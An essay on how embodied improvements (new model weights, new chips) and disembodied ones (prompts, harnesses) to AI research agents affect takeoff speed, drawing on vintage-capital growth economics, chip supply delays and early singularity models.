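# Embodied and disembodied improvement of AI researchers, and its effect on takeoff speed

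## What it means to upgrade an AI researcher

A company that writes a better prompt for its AI research agents can improve every running copy the same day. If it invents a better way to train models, its agents don't improve until it has trained a new model, which can take months. Economists would call the better prompt disembodied progress and the better training method embodied progress, a distinction they first drew for machines in the postwar American economy. The distinction matters for AI because AI systems now do much of the work of AI research, so a better system can do better work on the next one. The speed of that loop depends partly on how long each discovery takes to come into use.

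In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect figures on how far AI research and development has been automated. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development with people giving no more than broad oversight, and by August it did 26%. People still do a good deal of the work. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

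### Weights, chips and harness

An AI researcher is a running AI system that does AI research, and it has three parts. One is the weights, a file of numbers (trillions of them in some models) that are set by training and determine how the model behaves. This file does not wear out. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, note that a model from 2024 answers a question today just as it did when it came out. The model can still lose value because something better exists, and economists call this loss obsolescence. They call all the capital of one generation a vintage. The term suits a model version because its weights stay the same after release.

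An AI model's weights must run on chips to do any work. Each running copy is an instance, and the computing power that runs instances is inference compute, as distinct from training compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats training as a one-time cost. The trained weights are non-rival, meaning that one use does not interfere with another, so the developer can copy them to any number of instances without training again. But every instance needs its own chip time, and chips are expensive and slow to make. When *GATE* appeared, Nvidia's H100, then the leading chip for training, cost about $30,000, and a new chip factory took roughly two years from the start of construction to production.

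So the stock of chips limits the size of the workforce, which Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI. The company has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate counts as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more compute to run than today's AI, but it may well need more at first. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, considers a case in which AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million instances would then do the work of a few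 thousand people.

The third part is the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent. A harness might let the model use a web browser, or pass the work of one instance to another for checking. Developers can rewrite the harness without training a model or buying chips.

### Embodied and disembodied improvement

An improvement is embodied if it takes effect only through new units, such as new chips or newly trained weights. It is disembodied if it raises the output of units already in use. (The word has nothing to do with robots here, although "embodied AI" usually means exactly that.)

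Whether an improvement is embodied or disembodied depends on which part of the AI researcher is being considered. A new model is embodied in its weights, because releasing it does not improve the old weights. The same advance is disembodied with respect to chips, because the new model can run on chips that have been in the data center for years. A faster chip is embodied in hardware, because the old chips stay as slow as they were, but it is disembodied with respect to weights, because it can run weights that already exist. A better prompt is disembodied with respect to both, since it needs neither new weights nor new chips.

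*GATE* measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. It treats software progress as disembodied, so gains apply to the whole existing stock of compute, and hardware progress as embodied in chips, so gains apply only to new purchases. If software becomes 10% more efficient, effective compute rises by 10%. If chips become 10% better and this year's purchases make up a third of the stock, effective compute rises by about 3%.

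This is right about chips but leaves out the wait for new weights. *GATE* models training as a continuous flow because training budgets grow so fast that the latest additions dominate the total, and because developers can release intermediate versions during training. That seems a fair simplification for modeling how AI changes the economy over many years, but it is harder to defend when the question is what happens within a few months.

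A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. The debate over it concerns timescales of a few months. Forethought counts nearly everything except hardware as software, including model architectures, training algorithms, data, fine-tuning (a short extra round of training), prompts and harnesses, so the category contains both embodied and disembodied improvements. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software partly because developers can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, while better hardware has to go through years of manufacturing and construction. This is true of a prompt and of a model that has already been trained, but a new model has to be trained first, and Chan and colleagues list long training runs among the things that could slow an explosion down.

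Whether improvements to AI researchers are embodied or disembodied affects takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from matching human researchers to far exceeding them. A fast takeoff leaves governments and companies less time to notice problems and respond. Takeoff can be fast without acceleration. As Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, if AI made research run at a steady ten times its human pace, each year would bring a decade of progress.

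### The growth law

Most formal work on the subject starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the core of what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant for how productive that labor is. The exponent λ describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress at any moment, but if it is lower, they make less than that because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If β is 0, a fixed workforce improves A by a constant percentage each year. If β is above 0, that percentage falls over time, which is why human research has needed more and more people to keep up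 its pace.

Now let AI do all the research. If A is the efficiency with which software uses compute, and C is the stock of compute assigned to research, then the amount of AI labor is

L = C·A

Putting this into the first equation gives dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β). Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, everything on the right is constant except the last term. As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if the two are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers often write the condition for a rising growth rate as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to software research. This is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

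Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a more general form of this condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Progress accelerates on its own if a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1%, counting every route by which A affects its own growth. In Jones's equation, the direct route contributes 1−β and the route through AI labor contributes λ, so the sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. They roughly estimate that the loop is still too weak. For progress to accelerate on its own, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite benchmark score, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain has been about 9%, though it has been rising. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a second loop, in which AI raises economic output and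 the extra output pays for more research, which can produce explosive growth where software alone would not.

### Three kinds of growth

In a toy model from Forethought, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If ideas get harder to find so quickly that the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. The times keep shrinking, so that infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total.

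That last case is singular growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date if the model held throughout. It is a type of superexponential growth, which is any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. The table gives one example of each.

| Growth | Months per doubling | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | 20 months | 200 months |
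| Superexponential, not singular | 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 … | 5.9 months | 10.4 months |
| Singular | 2, 1.5, 1.125, 0.84 … | 7.5 months | just under 8 months |

The singular path is the slower of the two accelerating paths for the first thirty doublings. An observer in the early months could not tell from the pace alone which path would end in a singularity, and Ord makes the same point about real measurements. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Some limit would take over first, and the singular curve is only meant to fit the period before it does.

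In the growth law with L = C·A, the middle row of the table cannot occur, because growth is singular whenever λ exceeds β. Ord argues that this results from the form of the equation, and that the middle row becomes the normal case once each cycle of the loop takes some minimum time.

### What L = C·A leaves out

The equation L = C·A has no delay term, so it assumes that any improvement that raises A immediately raises the output of every AI researcher.

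How good this assumption is depends on what A measures. A could measure inference efficiency. If each copy needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likens this gain to population growth among automated researchers. But A could also measure training efficiency, in which case the gain is a more capable model rather than more copies. Chan and colleagues treat the more capable model as equivalent to proportionally more researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. The two gains also differ in timing. In a Forethought research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson writes that better prompting, better tool use and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that running the model takes less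 compute, can be applied instantly. The same may be true of fine-tuning, but not of a method that works only in the next training run.

Chan and colleagues' own projection shows the gap. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from historical estimates. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers get more productive as they crowd together, so the numbers are best read as rough. With these values, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the third takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes about two weeks. Progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half.

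The 4.5-month doubling time is for training efficiency. AI researchers benefit from those gains only when a new model is trained, which can take three months or more. From the third doubling on, AI researchers in the projection benefit from discoveries sooner than a training run of that length would allow. Chan and colleagues mention that developers might get around this by continuing to improve one model after its main training run, or by using efficiency gains to reach a given level of capability with less training. They say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

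## Machines in the postwar American economy: where the theory comes from

The assumption that an improvement reaches every AI researcher at once has a close precedent. In 1957 the American economist Robert Solow published a way of measuring technological progress that made the same assumption about machines, and it became the standard method. He wrote output as

y = z F(k, l)

where k is the stock of capital, l is labor and z is the state of technology. When z rises by 1%, the same machines and workers produce 1% more, however old the machines are. Nobody can observe z directly, so economists calculate it as a remainder. They take the growth of output per hour of work and subtract the part that comes from each worker having more capital.

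Using this method for the United States, Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001) find in *Accounting for Growth* that z grew by an average of 0.96% a year after the war, and that its growth slowed sharply around 1973. Taken at face value, this oddly implies that technology almost stood still during the decades that brought the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet.

### Solow's second model

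Solow doubted the assumption long before 1973. In a 1960 paper, he objected to the idea that "old and new capital equipment participate equally in technical change" (the paper is quoted at length in Diewert (2008), *The Aggregation of Capital over Vintages in a Model of Embodied Technical Progress*). This idea treated all progress as if it came from time-and-motion studies, in which an observer finds a better way to organize the same workers and machines. Solow thought that most innovations have no effect until someone builds them into new equipment.

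In the 1960 model, progress enters only through investment. The capital stock is a sum over vintages:

k(t) = ∫ e^(−δs) q(t−s) i(t−s) ds, with s running from 0 to infinity

Here s is the age of a machine. The term i(t−s) is the number of machines that firms bought s years ago, and q(t−s) is the quality of a new machine at that time. The term e^(−δs) is the fraction of those machines that still work, if a share δ of the stock wears out each year. This δ is not the research constant in the growth law. The product of the three terms is what machines of age s contribute today, and the integral adds up the contributions from all ages.

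The important term is q(t−s), which means that a machine keeps the quality it had when it was new. If progress were disembodied, the term would be q(t), and every machine would have today's quality. In the 1960 model, an economy that stops investing gets no benefit from new inventions.

The sum also treats machines of different vintages as interchangeable after adjusting for quality, so two machines of quality 1 do the work of one machine of quality 2.

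### The average machine and the best machine

The vintage sum shows how far the average machine lags behind the newest one. Suppose that the number of machines grows at a rate n, that machines wear out at a rate δ, and that the quality of new machines grows at a rate γ. Purchases must then also grow at n. The number of machines of age s is proportional to e^(−(δ+n)s), and the quality of each one, relative to a new machine, is e^(−γs). Averaging over all ages gives

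average quality / best quality = (δ + n) / (δ + n + γ)

If machines wear out at 10% a year, their number grows at 2% and new machines improve at 4%, the average machine is 12/16, or 75%, as good as a new one. New machines were that good about seven years ago. The average improves by 4% a year, as new machines do, so it stays about seven years behind them.

A single invention spreads slowly through the same stock. Suppose all machines built from today onward are 10% better than they would have been. After one year, about 11% of the machines in use have the improvement. The improvement takes nearly six years to reach half of them and 19 years to reach 90%. A disembodied improvement of the same size would reach all of them on the first day.

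If machines wear out faster or their number grows faster, the stock is younger and the gap is smaller. The spread of electric power through American factories in the early 1900s provides some evidence for this. In a study that Greenwood and Jovanovic cite, the economic historian Paul David attributes the slow pace of that spread partly to the durability of the old water and steam equipment. Fast-growing industries, such as tobacco and fabricated metal, tended to adopt electricity first.

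A constant rate of wear leaves out the owner's decision to scrap a machine that still works. Solow, James Tobin and two co-authors added this decision in 1966. In their model, each machine needs a fixed amount of labor, and wages rise as technology improves. Suppose a machine needs one worker and produces $60,000 of output a year. If the wage starts at $40,000 and grows by 2% a year, it passes $60,000 after about 20 years, and the owner retires the machine as obsolete even if it runs as well as ever. An old AI model is in a similar position, because the chips it occupies could be running a newer one.

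### Phelps's result

In *The New View of Investment*, Phelps (1962) built a model with both kinds of progress and found that the delay does not slow growth in the long run, because the long-run growth rate depends on the total rate of progress and not on how much of it is embodied.

This follows from the growth rates. Let α be capital's share of income. Output per worker grows at the rate of disembodied progress, g_z, plus α times the growth of quality-adjusted capital per worker. In the long run, investment keeps pace with output while each new machine improves at g_q, so capital per worker grows at g + g_q, where g is the growth of output per worker. Solving for g gives

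g = (g_z + α g_q) / (1 − α)

If instead all machines, old and new, improved together at the rate g_q, the improvement would directly raise output by α g_q a year. Output per worker would grow at the same rate in both cases: 1.7% a year with a capital share of 30% and machines improving at 4% a year.

Embodiment lowers the level of output. In the example above, it makes the capital stock 25% less effective than if every machine had the best quality. This lowers output by about 8% directly, and by about 12% once lower output has reduced investment. Since output per worker grows at 1.7%, the economy with embodied progress reaches each level about seven years after the economy with disembodied progress, the same lag as for the machines.

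Embodiment actually speeds up the economy's return to its long-run path after a disturbance, because better new machines make the old ones a smaller part of the total. In the example, half of any gap closes in about six years, compared with eight if progress were disembodied.

Solow recalled a similar result in his Nobel lecture. In his model, the long-run growth rate does not depend on the share of income that a country invests. A country that invests more gets a younger and larger capital stock, and so a higher level of output, but it eventually grows at its old rate.

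The result holds only if progress comes from outside the economy at a steady rate. If γ keeps rising, the average machine falls further behind the best. And if machines help produce progress, a less effective stock of machines will produce less of it.

### How much of American growth was embodied?

Edward Denison, who did much of the early accounting of American growth, wrote in 1964 that "the whole embodied question is of little importance for policy". He had calculated that making the capital stock a year younger would hardly change output. In the example, a stock one year younger has machines about 4% better, which raises output once, by a little over 1%. Greenwood and Jovanovic object that the best policy depends on where progress comes from. For instance, if firms that make machines learn from each other's experience, a subsidy for machine-making can leave everyone better off.

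In 1966, Dale Jorgenson argued that data on output and inputs cannot distinguish embodied from disembodied progress. Suppose that output grows 1.2% a year faster than the growth in workers and machines can explain. Better organization could have made everything 1.2% more productive each year. Alternatively, new machines could be getting 4% better each year, which would also add 1.2% if capital's share of income is 30%. Both explanations fit the data, so telling them apart requires a separate measure of machine quality.

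According to Hercowitz (1997), in *The "Embodiment" Controversy*, the answer matters for understanding how far technology depends on investment to raise output. Boucekkine, de la Croix and Licandro (2015), in *Vintage Capital Growth Theory*, blame the controversy and the mathematical difficulty of the models for the collapse of this line of research in the late 1960s. The research revived in the 1990s, partly because new data had become available.

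The most important new data were the equipment prices in Robert Gordon's 1990 index, which corrected for improvements in quality. If equipment that does a given amount of computing, cutting or lifting keeps getting cheaper relative to consumer goods, the technology for making equipment must be improving faster than the technology for making consumer goods. The fall in relative prices therefore gives an estimate of q that does not rely on output figures.

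Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, used Gordon's prices for 1954 to 1990. They found that new equipment improved by 3.21% a year and that neutral progress, their term for the disembodied kind, was 0.39% a year. They gave equipment a 17% share of income and buildings 13%, and assumed that only equipment embodied progress. Putting these numbers into the formula gives (0.39 + 0.17 × 3.21) / 0.70, or growth of 1.34% a year in consumption per hour, with embodied progress accounting for 58% of it.

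Later estimates vary. A similar calculation by Greenwood and Jovanovic gives 63%. Araujo and Teixeira (2010), in *Investment Specific Technological Progress and Structural Change*, report other work that found about 70% for the United States and about 50% for Canada between 1961 and 1996. The Canadian figure after 1974 was close to 100%.

Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell also said that Jorgenson's method of growth accounting was flawed and greatly understated the role of embodiment. In *Investment-specific technological change and growth accounting*, Oulton (2004) shows that their model is a special case of Jorgenson's. In this special case, one industry makes consumer goods and another makes equipment, and they use the same technology except that productivity grows faster in the equipment industry. Neutral progress is then productivity growth in consumer goods, and embodied progress is the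 difference in productivity growth between the two industries. So an improvement that looks embodied to the firm buying a machine may be disembodied in the factory that made it.

Oulton then compares their estimate with one based on data from Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, who relied on official price indexes. In those data, new equipment improved by only 1.23% a year. The two studies also measured different things. Greenwood and colleagues estimated how much of long-run growth comes from better equipment, including the extra investment it leads to. Traditional growth accounting measures how much of the economy's productivity growth happens in the industries that make equipment. Oulton calculates both measures with both sets of data.

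| Question | Greenwood and colleagues' data | Jorgenson and Stiroh's data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of long-run growth from better new equipment | 58% | 37% |
| Share of productivity growth in equipment-making industries | 42% | 33% |

Oulton concludes that the gap between 58% and 33% is due more to data than to method. This is true if one changes the data first, which lowers the estimate from 58% to 37%. But changing the method first lowers it from 58% to 42%, and then the method accounts for most of the gap. In either case the answer depends heavily on how fast equipment quality really improved, so Jorgenson's problem now lies in the price figures rather than the output figures. Oulton does not try to decide which price index is closer to the truth.

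### When progress comes from inside the economy

Phelps took the rate of progress as given. In the growth models economists developed from the 1980s on, progress results from what people and firms do, such as research, training or investment. *The importance of the embodied question revisited* (Boucekkine, del Río and Licandro, 1999) shows that in such models, embodiment can change the growth rate permanently.

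In their model, progress comes from learning by doing. As the economy accumulates capital, it gets better at producing consumer goods, which is disembodied progress, and better at making machines, which is embodied. Let m be the strength of the second kind of learning, meaning that 1% more capital per person makes new machines m% better. The total amount of learning is fixed, so a higher m means less of the first kind. Long-run growth in output per person is

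g = (R − δ − ρ) / (σ + m/(1−m))

R is what an extra unit of capital earns for its owner, ρ measures how impatient households are, and σ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. Raising m does not affect R, because the gain in one kind of learning offsets the loss in the other. But it raises the denominator, so growth falls.

The term m/(1−m) comes from obsolescence. A firm that buys a machine this year knows that next year's machines will be better, which will make its own less valuable. If the same progress were disembodied, the firm's machine would improve along with all the others. Embodiment therefore makes capital more expensive to own, so firms invest less. In Phelps's model, lower investment would not affect long-run growth. But here investment produces learning, so lower investment also reduces progress.

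The effect may be large. Boucekkine and colleagues calculate that the embodied share of American progress rose from about 52% before 1973 to 86% afterward. With their other values, the formula implies that this rise would lower long-run growth by nearly 30%. However, they chose those values to make the model reproduce the slowdown, so the exercise shows that obsolescence could have caused it under plausible assumptions, but not that it did.

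The same three economists later built a model in which new products displace old ones, in *Obsolescence Vs modernization in a Schumpeterian vintage capital model* (2000). The investment rate has a fundamental role in this model, which, as the title indicates, sets the cost of obsolescence against the benefit of more modern capital. So it would be wrong to conclude that embodiment always lowers growth. Phelps's result does not carry over to any of these models.

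AI research resembles these models more than Phelps's, because the machines do the research. If the average AI researcher is only 75% as good as the best one, AI labor is 25% lower, so the growth law gives slower progress even if obsolescence doesn't reduce investment. In Phelps's economy, the same shortfall would only have lowered the level of output.

### Replacement echoes

The 75% figure assumes that firms buy machines at a steadily growing rate. In practice, investment often comes in bursts. If firms buy unusually many machines in one year and each lasts ten years, they will have to replace many machines at once ten years later, and again ten years after that. Economists call these repeated bursts replacement echoes.

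Growth theorists of the 1960s expected their vintage models to produce echoes, but lost interest after Solow and his co-authors showed in 1966 that the echoes die out. Boucekkine, Germain and Licandro argue that the echoes disappeared because the 1966 model assumed that people save a constant share of their income, not because of the vintages. Under that assumption, investment has to follow total income, which changes smoothly, so it cannot jump whenever a large vintage retires. In their own model, households choose how much to save and do not mind consuming more in some years than in others, and the echoes persist.

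Echoes can also have a lasting effect. Boucekkine, Licandro and colleagues (1999), in *Vintage capital and the dynamics of the AK model*, add vintages to a model in which output is proportional to capital, so investment drives long-run growth. Growth then oscillates, and the echoes change the level of the economy's long-run path. In an economy like this, the gap between the average machine and the best one narrows after each wave of replacement and widens until the next.

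### Learning to use new machines

A firm may not get the full benefit of a new machine until people learn how to use it. Detailed inventory records from the Lawrence No. 2 cotton mill in Massachusetts, a well-known case, show no new equipment between 1836 and 1856. Yet output per hour grew by 2.3% a year, or almost 60% in all, as workers and managers got more out of the same machines. In a broader study of 2,000 firms, which Greenwood and Jovanovic also cite, learning raised a plant's productivity by 15% over its first 14 years.

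Learning of this kind is a disembodied improvement, but some of it applies only to one vintage of machine. The firm loses that part when it replaces the vintage, so a new machine may at first produce less than the old one did.

New technologies may also spread slowly because firms have not heard of them or prefer to wait and learn from others' mistakes. In one set of 21 products, output took about 15 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level. In a study of 265 innovations, the same rise took 41 years on average. The diesel locomotive arrived in the United States in 1925 but did not make up half of the locomotives in use until the early 1950s.

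Learning and slow adoption are another possible explanation for the slowdown after 1973. The vintage model alone makes the slowdown harder to explain, because if machines were improving quickly, effective capital was growing faster than the official figures suggested, and output should have grown faster too. Hornstein and Krusell (1996), in *Can Technology Improvements Cause Productivity Slowdowns?*, argue that faster embodied progress can reduce measured productivity for a time because more of the economy's machines are new and unfamiliar. They add that official statistics may miss improvements in the quality of what the new machines produce, especially in services. In their data, American output per worker grew by 1.9% a year from 1954 to 1973, shrank by 0.2% a year from 1973 to 1979, and grew by 1.1% a year from 1979 to 1993.

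Greenwood and Jovanovic estimate how long such a slowdown could last by simulating an economy in which the yearly improvement in new equipment rises from 3.5% to 5%. Productivity stalls at first and takes about 30 years to overtake the path it would have followed without the new technology. If firms need no time to learn, overtaking that path takes about 20 years. If they adopt the technology without delay but still have to learn, the slowdown is much milder.

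These lengths of time depend on assumptions about learning and adoption that are hard to check. Greenwood and Jovanovic assume a typical S-shaped adoption curve, with half of potential users adopting within about 25 years. Hornstein and Krusell call their findings suggestive but not conclusive, because the size of the slowdown depends on how fast people learn and how much quality the statistics miss, and little is known about either.

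## AI chips: improvement that arrives only in new hardware

AI chips are the clearest case of embodied improvement, because a chip's circuits don't change after it leaves the factory. Chipmakers also publish how many operations per second each model can perform. Economists had no comparably good measure of quality for postwar machines, so they could not agree on how fast those machines improved.

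*AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, which also built *GATE*, uses published speeds to convert all AI chips into H100-equivalents. For example, Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100s. Real performance can differ from the published speed, but nobody has to infer it from prices.

### From a design to a working chip

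The first delay is design. Ord mentions that AI could help design better chips for existing manufacturing processes and develop new tools and processes for making faster ones. Design is mostly thinking, simulation and testing, so fast AI researchers could probably shorten it more than any later step.

The next step is fabrication. A factory can make a new design with its existing equipment if the design suits its current process, but a new process needs new equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a major factory upgrade takes about two years. The equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the factory must then install it and reduce the share of defective chips. Building a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, including permits. Even a customer who orders tens of thousands of chips already in production waits about half a year.

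The chips then need a building and electricity. A data center for hundreds of thousands of chips typically takes one to two years to build, although xAI finished one with over 100,000 H100s in 122 days. The largest sites need more than a gigawatt, which may require a new power plant. Large American plants have historically taken two to six years to build, but Epoch AI expects plants for AI data centers to take two to three because demand is strong.

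These delays overlap because a company can start on the building and the power supply before the chip exists, then fill the building with the newest chips available when it opens. So a better chip design for an existing manufacturing process might reach its first users less than a year after engineers finish it, while a new process could take two to five years.

The longer delays mainly limit how many chips companies can add. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. By that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster that the trend would produce around 2030 would arrive around 2035. The expected slowdown has not clearly appeared. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of slowing were not statistically significant and might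 reflect a lull between chip generations.

### How far the average chip is behind

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled during 2025. The stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Some of this growth comes from better chips and some from more of them. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips than in the previous quarter, but twice as much computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 20% faster than in the previous quarter.

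New generations take over sales quickly. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, but The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue. The newer B300 brought in more than half. Nvidia has since started shipping the next generation, Rubin.

The chips in use are older than the chips on sale, because owners keep old ones running. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years, so many chips from 2023 are probably still in use, but they make up little of the total. If the stock triples every year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old and eight-ninths is less than two years old, even if owners never retire a chip.

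The average-quality formula for vintages gives the gap between the average chip and the best one, based on how fast chips wear out, grow in number and improve. Electricity often limits a data center, so it makes sense to count units of power rather than chips. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's power capacity grew from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its computing capacity grew about 17-fold. Computing capacity per gigawatt therefore rose by almost 80% in two years.

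The table assumes that chips last five years on average, so about 20% retire each year. The rates are continuously compounded, so tripling in a year counts as 110%. The world row uses OpenAI's rate of improvement.

| Stock | Wear | Growth in number | Improvement of new units | Average quality / best quality | Average lags newest by | New design reaches half the stock in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
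| Postwar machines (earlier example) | 10% | 2% | 4% | 75% | 7 years | 6 years |
| OpenAI's chips, 2024–2025 | 20% | 113% | 29% | 82% | 8 months | 6 months |
| World's AI chips, 2025 | 20% | 81% | 29% | 78% | 10 months | 8 months |
| AI chips if their number stopped growing | 20% | 0% | 29% | 41% | 3 years | 3.5 years |
| World's AI chips if they improved three times as fast | 20% | 81% | 86% | 54% | 9 months | 8 months |

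The average AI chip is about as good, relative to the best chip, as the average machine in the postwar example was relative to the best machine. But the average chip is less than a year behind the best, compared with seven years for the machine, because everything about the stock of chips changes much faster.

The short lag depends on rapid growth in the stock of chips. If companies only replaced chips as they wore out, the average chip would be about three years behind and less than half as good as a new one. If AI researchers made new chips improve three times as fast, the average chip would be 54% as good as the best, down from 78%, so some of the gain would be slow to reach the researchers.

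These figures are rough. The gap widens when a new generation of chips such as Rubin appears, then narrows as it spreads. Epoch AI also counts chips when they are delivered, and some then wait to be installed. The times in the last column start with the first deliveries, so they exclude design and fabrication. These delays make it hard for better chips to contribute much to an acceleration that lasts only a few months.

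### Chips in the GATE model

*GATE*'s treatment of hardware as embodied comes from its equation for the stock of computing power. Q is the stock, I is spending on new chips, H is the computing power that a dollar buys and δ is the share of the stock lost each year:

dQ/dt = I·H − δQ

H multiplies only current spending, so a rise in H doesn't improve chips bought in earlier years. This is Solow's 1960 vintage model, with H as the quality of new machines.

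*GATE* also has an equation for effective compute, C, which includes the efficiency of software, S:

dC/dt = C·(dS/dt)/S − δC + I·H·S

The first term applies gains in software to the whole existing stock. There is no matching term for gains in hardware.

The model sets δ at about 30% a year to cover physical failure and obsolescence. This implies an average life of a little over three years, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. An obsolete chip still runs as fast as it did before, so obsolescence belongs in this equation only if owners switch old chips off, for instance to free electricity for new ones.

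In *GATE*, money spent on chips adds computing power immediately, and the model discourages rapid expansion by making it expensive. The cost rises more than in proportion to the speed of expansion. With illustrative values for the two cost parameters (a = 1 and χ = 3), buying new chips at a rate of 10% of the existing stock a year costs 1.1 times the basic price, rising to 2.3 times at a rate of 100% and 4.3 times at 200%. A rich enough buyer in the model can therefore get any amount of computing power at once, whereas in reality a new factory takes years at almost any price. In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* does not explicitly model such delays, and doubts the model's finding that the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI today.

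### A singularity in four years

People were describing a loop between AI and hardware long before AI could do research. In the best-known version, computer researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. Once the researchers are themselves AI systems running on those computers, the first doubling makes them twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

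2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Ord credits this example to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, whose 1985 paper describes a loop in which AI speeds up hardware progress but does not contain the series. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the series from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected on a mailing list that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for why computing power would double every two years of the researchers' own sped-up time.

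One reason it might not is that the series leaves out the time needed to make the chips. Suppose that manufacturing and installing each generation takes a year, however fast the researchers think. The doublings then take 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25 years, and approach one year. Ten doublings take about 14 years instead of just under four, and growth becomes close to exponential.

The series also assumes that all AI researchers always run on the newest machines. Copying their weights to new chips is easy, but there have to be enough new chips. If only a tenth of the chips are new, only a tenth of the computing stock gets faster. That might be enough if progress depends on a few researchers whose results the others are waiting for, since those few could get the new chips first, but not if it depends on the total amount of research.

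Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, does not make this second assumption. His model has two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, relative to its original size. R is spending on AI computers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. In the first equation, only new spending benefits from the latest x. Computers bought earlier keep the power they had, as in *GATE*. In the second equation, a larger community makes x grow faster, with A chosen so that the original community doubles x every four years.

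Combining the two equations gives dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. Once c is large, it grows roughly in proportion to its own square, so it reaches infinity in a finite time. In Solomonoff's main example, ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain cost $100 million and society spends $10 million a year on them. R is then 0.1, and c reaches infinity after about 11 years. If R is 1, it does so after about four and a half years.

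In this model, embodiment delays the singularity but does not prevent it. If computers already bought improved along with new ones, the singularity dates would be about 7 years and 2.9 years. The model still reaches a singularity because each discovery immediately improves the machines on sale. A fixed delay between discovery and improvement would remove the singularity, as Ord shows for feedback loops in general.

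Solomonoff also thought the equations would break down before they reached infinity, most likely because the price of computing would start to fall more slowly. He thought the community could still grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that the model describes the growth of a single technological community, not of the whole economy.

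The roboticist Hans Moravec modeled a simpler loop in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), where W is the world's knowledge and V is the speed of its computers. Each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so V = e^W. Computers produce knowledge in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V. The solution is V = −1/t, which rises slowly at first and becomes infinite at t = 0.

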